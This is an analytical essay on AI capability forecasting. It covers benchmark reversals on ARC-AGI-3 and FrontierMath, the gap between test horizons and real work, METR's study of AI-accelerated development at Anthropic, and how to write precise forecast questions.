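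A survey that Yudkowsky cites asked 352 AI researchers when machines would outperform people. Those asked about "all occupations" gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance within 121 years. Others, randomly assigned to a question about "every task", gave 44 years. Readers of his essay pointed out that the first group had just estimated dates for a series of individual jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later. Either way, an estimate that changes by 77 years with the form of the question is a weak basis for premise 4.

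Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, makes a broader claim, that AI no longer has the stable, well-understood limitations it used to have. Until about 2015 it was easy to name simple things that people could do and AI couldn't. He describes how three of these limits fell:

| Ability | Test introduced | AI beat the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in images | 2010 | 2015 |
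| Transcribing phone calls | 2000 | 2017 |
| Resolving ambiguous words | 2010–2011 | 2022, on a harder version |

Karnofsky acknowledges that researchers sometimes tuned systems to these particular tests, but argues that the change is still real because ordinary products now do all three things well. This is convincing for the three abilities, but systems took between five and about seventeen years to pass the human score on them, so the record gives little idea of when systems will overcome the next limit. His claim is also about cognitive tasks. Robots' trouble with unfamiliar objects has been a fairly stable limitation, and agents have never been reliable enough to do long jobs without supervision.

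### How much absence should count

Years of failure are some evidence that success is far away. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely people thought success was in each of those years.

Suppose somebody rolls a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that the expected number of further rolls is 20 no matter how many have already failed. Similarly, if the yearly chance of an AI breakthrough were constant and known, years without one would not change the expected wait. But nobody knows that chance, and repeated failure is evidence that it is low.

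Consider three hypotheses about a missing capacity, which seem equally likely at first. On the first, it has a 30% chance of arriving each year. On the second, it has a 5% chance, and on the third it will never arrive. After n years without it, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the chance of that many failures, where h is the yearly chance of arrival:

new weight ∝ old weight × (1 − h)ⁿ

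The weights are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Years without arrival | 30% a year | 5% a year | Never | Chance of arrival next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 9% | 40% | 51% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 2% | 37% | 61% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 26% | 74% | 1.3% |

Five years of failure nearly eliminate the fast hypothesis and cut the chance of arrival in the following year by more than half, so past failures are relevant to the forecast. But the 5% hypothesis gains weight, and the chance that the capacity arrives within the next ten years is still about 24%, down from 46% at the start.

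This calculation assumes that the yearly chance never changes, which is unrealistic if the tools are improving. A failed year is much weaker evidence if researchers lacked something they needed to succeed. Karpathy's early web agent, for instance, came before good language models existed, so its failure was poor evidence about agents in 2026.

Partial progress can also offset years without full success. Suppose that in the fifth year a prototype does something new, a result with a 60% chance if the fast hypothesis is true, 30% if the slow one is true, and 5% if the capacity will never arrive. Multiplying the weights by these chances raises the probability of arrival the following year from 4.6% to 10.9%, which reverses almost all of the drop caused by five years of failure.

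That depends on the result being much less likely if the capacity will never arrive. If its chances were 60%, 50% and 40%, the probability would rise only to 5.6%. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect many impressive results to be weaker evidence of this kind: nobody knows in advance how hard a task is, so the first famous challenges that AI meets will tend to be those whose difficulty people had overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that a computer could win at chess with methods that didn't work for much else.

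### How success can seem to come all at once

A job may need several capacities at once. Suppose closing the monthly accounts requires an agent to read documents, apply the rules, use the software, write explanations and remember what staff told it last month. It does each of the first four correctly 95% of the time but remembers what it needs only 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes the job with probability:

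0.95⁴ × 0.10 ≈ 8%

Raising the last figure to 95% increases the agent's success rate from 8% to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The company sees a nearly useless agent suddenly become good at the job, even though developers changed only one of its five capacities. Improving the other four from 95% to 99% instead would have raised the success rate only to about 10%. Years of progress on most of the capacities can therefore be almost invisible in a record of completed jobs.

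The same arithmetic supports the sceptics when more than one capacity is missing. If the agent also identified the applicable rules only 10% of the time, it would complete less than 1% of jobs, and fixing its memory would raise that only to 8%. If LeCun and Sifakis are each right about a different missing capacity, progress on one might not raise the completion rate much until somebody develops the other.

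### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

A benchmark of simple puzzle games shows how quickly a near-total failure can end. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games on a coloured grid with no instructions. The agent must work out what its moves do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The foundation says humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two out of ten members of the public completed each one on first seeing it.

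Agents get credit for completing a level in few moves. If a good human player needs h moves and the agent takes a, its score for the level is:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

An agent that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25%, and one that takes four times as many moves scores about 6%. Squaring the ratio of moves exaggerates progress somewhat, because halving the number of moves can quadruple the score.

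All the results in this table come from a minimal scaffold, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

In March, it was fair to say that frontier models couldn't learn an unfamiliar game, but within six months that was no longer true. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the benchmark's designers had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it could solve the games. Instead, they found that once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person.

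Astra's higher score, 99.9%, also spread widely. It came from a different scaffold, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is a mistake because Sol used the minimal scaffold.

The scaffold's effect shows how one missing part can hold back a whole system. In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted its oldest records when they grew too long. The model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old records, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.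 OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Still, both tests used the same model, so its memory of the game must have caused most of the difference.

However, a scaffold that works well for one game can be useless for another. The foundation describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on a different game. Developers may also have trained newer models on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, partly because Gemini 3 used their colour code correctly without being told it. To limit this problem, the foundation made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes Astra's result harder to dismiss.

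### FrontierMath Tier 4

AI performance in mathematics improved almost as quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes 43 exceptionally hard problems with answers that a program can check. The hardest would take a specialist days. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported a best score of 6.3% that July, with most leading models at zero. By January 2026 the record was 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March, and in September OpenAI claimed 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*.

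Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated, according to the Chinese outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

These scores aren't perfectly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven in June 2026. But even if no model could have scored on any of those 19, a perfect model would have got 62% on the old set. The errors might have hidden some of the earlier models' ability, but they can't explain a rise from 6% to 98%.

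OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the problems. That could have inflated its models' scores, but the one available check found no sign of this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI couldn't see and 25% of those it could. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and nobody has published the same comparison for Astra.

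A first success on a problem can also come well before reliable success. The News' *AI cracks two-decade-old math problem, shocks mathematician* describes a FrontierMath problem related to work that the Polish mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki had pursued for nearly 20 years. GPT-5.4 solved it once in 11 attempts. Someone who saw only the first few attempts would probably have concluded that the model couldn't solve the problem.

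### What the reversals imply for real work

The two benchmarks are good evidence that a low score need not be permanent, but much weaker evidence that work is about to change as fast as the scores did. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and a definite end, and nothing moves until the agent does. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that Astra's result doesn't make Astra human-level AI. FrontierMath consists of checkable problems, the kind on which training works best.

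Performance on OpenAI's own research tasks rose far less over roughly the same months. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use.

Even within mathematics, success on a closed set of problems doesn't carry over fully to open research. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved 3% of them and the others solved none. This result need not be a stable limit, since 3% is higher than any leading model scored on ARC-AGI-3 in March. Human mathematicians hadn't solved these problems either, so solving even two of them on a fixed budget is impressive.

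### "Cannot be ruled out" fits every date

Sceptics can fairly point to Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. They were nowhere near it in 1985. Turing's answer, that present inability doesn't rule out later success, would have been a correct reply to anyone who objected in 1965 that computers couldn't even recognise a face, but Simon's forecast still failed.

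A forecaster can use the reply that later arrival can't be ruled out to defend a date of 2030, 2050 or 2100 equally well, and if the date passes, can choose another and use the reply again. People who promised driverless cars by 2020 could have used it every year. The reply is also compatible with a probability of 1% or 90%, and a company deciding whether to train new accounts clerks needs to know which is closer.

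A related objection to Yudkowsky's historical examples is that he chose cases in which experts were too pessimistic. He admits that people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was. Without a count of all such forecasts, we can't know how often something predicted to take fifty years takes only two. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a similar complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao, that people announce AI's successes in his field but not its failures, and call the result a numerator without a denominator. The Wright and Fermi examples have the same problem, and a collection of cases like Simon's would be just as one-sided.

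If experts can't see more than a year or two ahead, that also undermines confident predictions that AI will arrive soon. Yudkowsky largely accepts this. He suggests that the best forecasters before a great invention were probably those who said it could come tomorrow or in decades. His argument therefore supports a wide range of dates, and defending a narrow, early range requires other evidence, such as a measured trend in the work.

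His main purpose, though, was to argue against waiting for a clear sign before working on the dangers of AI. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start preparing now. Karnofsky is also mainly concerned with policy for risks that may develop quickly. A modest chance of something very harmful can be a good enough reason to prepare for it, so "it can't be ruled out" supports an argument for preparing better than it supports a forecast.

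### Limits of a method

Some failures are evidence that a method will never succeed, however long people keep improving it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this case against the AI programs of his time in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He compared the field's early successes to climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon. The programs mostly applied explicit rules to explicit facts. Dreyfus argued that human skill depends on a sense of what matters in a situation, which people can't fully write down as rules, so adding more rules would not produce it.

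Present inability does not by itself show that a method will never reach X. A sound argument that the method has a ceiling below X would show this, because no rate of progress within the method could then reach X. Dreyfus gave a reason for such a ceiling as well as a list of failures.

People easily mistake a description of the present for a forecast. Hubert Dreyfus remarked on how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His opponents treated the loss as a refutation. Dreyfus replied that he had only been describing the chess programs of the day. That is a fair defence, but it also means that his remark was no evidence about later programs.

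His criticism of rule-based AI looks much better in hindsight. Computers became good at recognising objects and speech by learning from examples, not by following rules that people had written down. The breakthrough in images came in 2012, 47 years after his paper. Somebody who accepted his argument in 1965 and predicted a long delay would have been right, but they couldn't have worked out from the argument alone how long another method would take to develop.

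The ARC Prize Foundation describes a more recent limit that lasted only a few years. Language models did poorly on its first set of puzzles, from 2019, even as developers trained them on far more data. In late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models began to solve them. The foundation says that models without a reasoning step still did poorly in March 2026. People who thought that more training data alone would never be enough therefore seem to have been right, but they would have been badly wrong to conclude that AI would not solve the puzzles for decades.

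A claim about a ceiling is easier to judge when it's clear which systems it covers. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 and other models repeatedly, and its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that they would never solve more than 70% of the benchmark, no matter how many attempts they had. Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest tier doesn't refute that estimate, because Astra wasn't one of those models. But anyone using the estimate to predict what AI would do in 2026 would have needed another reason to think the next models would have the same ceiling.

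## What the gap implies for forecast dates

Someone who thinks present methods will eventually be good enough for a job still has to estimate when. The date depends on how far the systems have to go and how fast they are improving, and the gap between tests and real work can affect both. A level gap usually adds months or a few years to a forecast, while a trend gap can add decades.

### Converting a level gap into a delay

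Suppose agents' time horizon on real work is always their test horizon divided by G. When they reach 40 hours on tests, they still have to improve by a factor of G to reach 40 hours at work. If horizons double every d months, this takes:

delay = d × log₂(G)

| Size of the gap (G) | Doublings | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
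| 33 | 5.0 | 20 months | 35 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

A gap ten times as large adds only 3.3 doublings, so people can disagree widely about the gap and still forecast fairly similar dates. Naam estimated a factor of 33 for OpenAI, while Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that agents' horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies look two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Going from a factor of 3 to 33 moves the date by 14 months at the faster pace and two years at the slower one.

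The size of the gap also depends on the test. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that agents' 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify is about 20 times their horizon on METR's suite. The Redwood writer had expected a factor of about four. A forecaster who started from the horizon on those tasks and corrected only for the difference between METR's suite and company work would predict a date more than four doubling times too early.

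Naam's disputed estimate is that agents at OpenAI had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026. Suppose an employer wants them to do tasks that take a skilled person a 40-hour week. Those tasks are 150 times as long, a gap of 7.2 doublings.

| Doubling time | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 25 months | November 2028 |
| 4 months | 29 months | March 2029 |
| 7 months | 51 months | January 2031 |

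The four-month figure comes from press coverage of METR's chart in November 2026, and the seven-month figure from METR's original paper. The shortest figure comes from *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's January update, which averaged the trends for recent models. All three figures describe progress on tests. Applying them to work inside OpenAI assumes that the gap between test performance and performance on that work is a level gap.

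### When real work improves more slowly

If there is a trend gap, the wait depends on the doubling time for real work, which may be much longer. OpenAI's published success rates imply that its agents' 80% horizon rose from about 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. At that pace, the horizon doubles every 19 months. The agents would need 7.2 doublings to reach the 40-hour week, which would take more than 11 years, until early 2038.

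The same records give a much earlier date at 50% success. The implied 50% horizon was 133 minutes in October and doubled about every five months, so at that rate it would reach 40 hours in mid-2028. An employer who checks the work and can use an agent that succeeds half the time might therefore have one a decade before an employer who needs 80% success.

The 2038 date is extremely sensitive to small changes in one success rate. If agents had succeeded at 48%, instead of 46%, of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, the implied 80% horizon would have doubled since March, and the forecast would move more than seven years earlier, to the middle of 2030. Neither date deserves much weight, but the calculation does show that a forecaster needs to know the growth rate on real work far more than the size of today's gap.

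A trend gap also delays long tasks more than short ones. Suppose horizons start at 8.8 hours on tests and 16 minutes at work, and double every four months on tests and every eight at work. Agents would reach 40 hours at work about four years after doing so on tests. For tasks that take a 2,000-hour working year, the delay would be six years. With a level gap, the delay would be 20 months in both cases.

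If the real-work horizon doesn't grow at all, it will never reach the forecast milestone. This could happen even while models improve quickly, if the remaining failures came mostly from impossible requests and broken tools.

### The wait between ability and use

Agents may be able to do a job for some time before anybody lets them do it. The date of use is therefore:

date of use = date of ability + lag

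Suppose that in March 2029 an agent becomes good enough to do week-long accounting tasks alone. If a company's auditors want to see a year of supervised results, and changing the approval rules takes another six months, the agent starts working alone in September 2030. Faster progress in AI would bring the first date forward but might not shorten the 18 months after it.

The lag varies far more than the delay from a level gap. Factories took decades to get the main benefits of electricity, while one software company handed most of its coding to AI in under a year. A company can shorten the lag by preparing early, for example by collecting results from supervised use while agents are still improving. For supervised use the lag is often negative, because employers can start using an agent before it can do the whole job.

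People could agree on every doubling time and still give dates 20 years apart. Many who expect slow change have in mind a long lag after AI gains an ability, while those who expect fast change are often talking about the ability itself.

### Doublings of unequal difficulty

Forecasting a date by counting doublings only works if each doubling is about as hard as the last. METR's curve assumes this, but Nguyen and Fithian found in October 2026 that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. They estimated how difficulty rises with human time from the results of 26 models. When they held back some groups of tasks and predicted the results, their curves did better than a version of METR's on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the curves nearly coincided for the strongest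 models.

In the worked example, the stretch from 16 to 30 minutes lies in the easy region. If agents crossed it immediately, the forecast date would be about four months earlier, assuming a four-month doubling time. Agents would still need the other 6.3 doublings, from 30 minutes to 40 hours.

This makes the slow growth at OpenAI more puzzling. If its tasks were like METR's, the 80% horizon should have risen quickly from 13 minutes to more than 30. It didn't, which fits the idea that many of the failures there have little to do with task length. If so, neither METR's doubling time nor its difficulty scale is a good guide to the 80% horizon at OpenAI.

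METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so none is as long as a 40-hour work week. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should continue the pattern. Difficulty might level off again for tasks longer than a day or two, in which case horizons would rise sharply, or it might increase more steeply.

Outside software, the scale may not work at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which human time poorly predicted AI success at understanding videos, and another study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a four-hour accounting task is no harder for an agent than a one-hour task, a forecast in doublings of task length doesn't mean much for accounting work.

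### METR's study of Anthropic

A forecast can also fail because the pace changes. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development. According to METR's description, quoted by thezvi, its evidence included test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staff numbers, and about 15 interviews.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

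CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same share of METR's wider range, 1.3 to 3, would give 1.2 to 2.6.

Most of this help came from researchers using AI as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training a model. AI can evidently help researchers reach milestones sooner without much autonomy.

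There are several reasons to be careful with the 1.9:

- It depends on unreleased models. Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest of them, was 1.7. thezvi notes that, from public models alone, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the trend was otherwise unchanged.
- Progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, as METR acknowledged according to Infobae.
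- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of a report of about 100 pages. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment for much of the case.

Staff gave far higher estimates of their own gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, which seems right because the programmers in its first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

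Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions meant that the company under study decided which evidence the public could see.

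### Whether the faster pace will last

Another possible explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic spent more. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. This rules out the simplest version, but companies also spend money on experiments, data and staff, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

The cause of the acceleration matters because some kinds of acceleration are temporary. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the faster progress since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small part of companies' computing power. A company can multiply a small amount of computing power by ten several times, but once reinforcement learning uses a large share of the company's total, it can grow only as fast as that total. The essay therefore predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026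 or 2027. By November 2026 there was little sign of this, though the predicted period had another year left.

Acceleration caused by AI could instead compound, since better models would help build still better ones. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident in this assessment and that its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

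Even if the acceleration lasts, it may bring forecast dates for real work forward by less than it seems to, because METR measured it on well-specified tasks that are easy to verify. If progress on messy work has sped up equally, forecasts for that work that use the old doubling time are too late. But if it continues at its old pace, the level gap becomes a trend gap. Epoch AI traced the speed-up on its own measures to reasoning models, which train largely on checkable problems, so its results also don't settle whether progress on messy work has sped up.

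### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In the group's April update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines that milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

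METR's study changed the group's forecasts much more. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027. They roughly mean AI researchers so good that a company would rather have only them than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Eli Lifland's previous median was around 2030. All of them also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

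They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their main model, restricted to cases that match a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in *research taste*, the ability to choose good ideas and experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
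| Extending the growth in AI's usefulness per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of that data. One mistake there could move several dates together. The main model also gives a later date when Lifland and colleagues add the requirement that it match their estimate of a 1.2 speed-up for May.

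The size of the update is another reason for caution. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that the model was wrong, but couldn't establish why, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. METR's own range includes an AI speed-up of only 1.2, which would have been much less surprising given the model's forecasts.

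thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the change was in the right direction but too large. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argues that the people who changed their minds most had ignored similar claims from Anthropic and OpenAI for months. This is fair as a criticism of their earlier forecasts, but companies' claims about themselves are weaker evidence than an outside study, even a heavily redacted one.

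Whether *AI 2027* appears on track depends on what is measured. Second Thoughts reported that the group behind the scenario had judged progress to be at 65% of the predicted pace, but the increase in useful work from AI to be only 17% of what it had predicted. The overall score mostly reflected things like benchmark results and data centre construction. In November the same group calculated that, if METR is right, AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. These are different quantities, so the group may have been right both times.

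### What each forecast dates

| Event | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers more valuable than the best human team | Lifland and colleagues | Likely in 2027 |
| The same event | thezvi | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Claude leads research inside Anthropic | Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi | Mid-2027 |
| An AI researcher model at OpenAI | The Indian Express | Company target of March 2028 |
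| AI able to automate all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 |

None of these is a forecast of when ordinary employers will let agents work alone. The last row comes closest, but it concerns what AI will be able to do, and hospitals and banks might take years to use those abilities. Lifland and colleagues also assume nobody deliberately slows AI development much. If companies or governments did, the absence of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not show that the forecast was wrong.

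Even careful readers can misunderstand which event a forecast refers to. After METR's study, Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. thezvi distinguishes six events that "timelines" might refer to, from the development of a system with certain abilities to the death of everyone on Earth.

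Requiring physical abilities also changes the forecast dates. The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, and only the more demanding one requires a system that can assemble a model car. Cotra and Lee's dates for self-sufficient AI are later than any in the table.

### How much definitions and transfer explain

The conversion into doublings gives a rough idea of how much different choices matter:

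| Change in the forecast | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring 80% success at OpenAI and not 50% | 3.1 | 12 months | 21 months |
| Requiring year-long tasks and not week-long ones | 5.6 | 23 months | 40 months |
| Assuming a gap of 33 and not 3 | 3.5 | 14 months | 24 months |

In these examples, the forecast date depends more on how the milestone is defined than on the size of the level gap. At the slower pace, two people who agree about all the evidence could give dates more than five years apart if one means agents that are 50% reliable on week-long tasks and the other means agents that are 80% reliable on year-long tasks.

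That still can't explain differences of several decades, which come from expecting AI to improve more slowly at messy work than on tests, or from expecting a long lag before use. For agents at OpenAI, replacing a seven-month doubling time with the 19 months implied by the company's recent records adds about seven years to the date for week-long tasks, more than any single row in the table.

The choice of milestone also affects some forecasts much more than others. Lifland and colleagues would give fairly similar dates for AI research and for all white-collar work, because they expect superhuman AI researchers to soon develop the abilities that other jobs need. Somebody who thinks that those jobs depend on slow feedback and unrecorded knowledge could put the second date 20 years later. The two sides disagree about whether excellent AI research would quickly produce agents that are good at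 messy work, and the date when a superhuman AI researcher arrives wouldn't settle that.

*METR Time Horizons* gives three possibilities if test progress is really this fast: AI could master the benchmarks without becoming generally capable, the pace will soon slow, or general AI will arrive in the late 2020s. Someone who rejects the third should be able to say which of the other two they expect. If the benchmarks are missing something, test scores will keep rising quickly while AI's performance on real work falls further behind, whereas if the pace is temporary, progress on both will slow.

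### Writing a forecast question

A useful forecasting question must define its event precisely enough that people who disagree now will later agree on what happened. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to do this for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI". The writer gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but wanted a more precise one, with intermediate predictions that people could check along the way.

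To measure the gap, a forecaster needs separate questions about the same kind of work. These three all concern software tasks that take a skilled person about 40 hours:

| What the question is about | Example |
|---|---|
| Research milestone | Before 2029, will METR publish an estimated 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours for any AI system? |
| Autonomous performance | In December 2028, will any agent complete at least 80% of 200 such tasks, drawn at random from those that a named company's staff requested in 2026, without a person checking or correcting its steps? |
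| Deployment | In December 2028, will at least 10 of the 50 largest US software companies say that they routinely release agents' work on such tasks without a person reviewing it? |

The milestone question needs a rule that makes the answer "void" if METR stops publishing estimates or still has no suite that can measure 40 hours. Otherwise the answer would be "no" even if agents had become far better, and people would mistake a missing measurement for slow progress.

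For the performance question, the company has to fix the sample in advance, keep the agents from seeing the finished work, and let the people who made the requests judge the results. Agents should be able to ask those people what an unclear request means, as a new employee would, but not ask them to fix a mistake. With 200 tasks, an agent whose true success rate is 80% could easily score from 75% to 85%, so a narrow miss would be weak evidence. A forecaster who doesn't want to wait until 2028 could run the same test every six months on tasks of two to four hours.

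The deployment question has to keep the same wording and count only unreviewed work. When the US Census Bureau changed its question about AI use, its figures became hard to compare. If reviewed work counted too, a company whose programmers check every line of AI-written code would count the same as one whose programmers had stopped checking.

A fourth question could measure the lag directly: if an agent passes the performance test, will 10 of those 50 companies be releasing such work without review within two years? Someone who expects adoption to take decades should give this a low probability even if they think an agent will pass the test next year.
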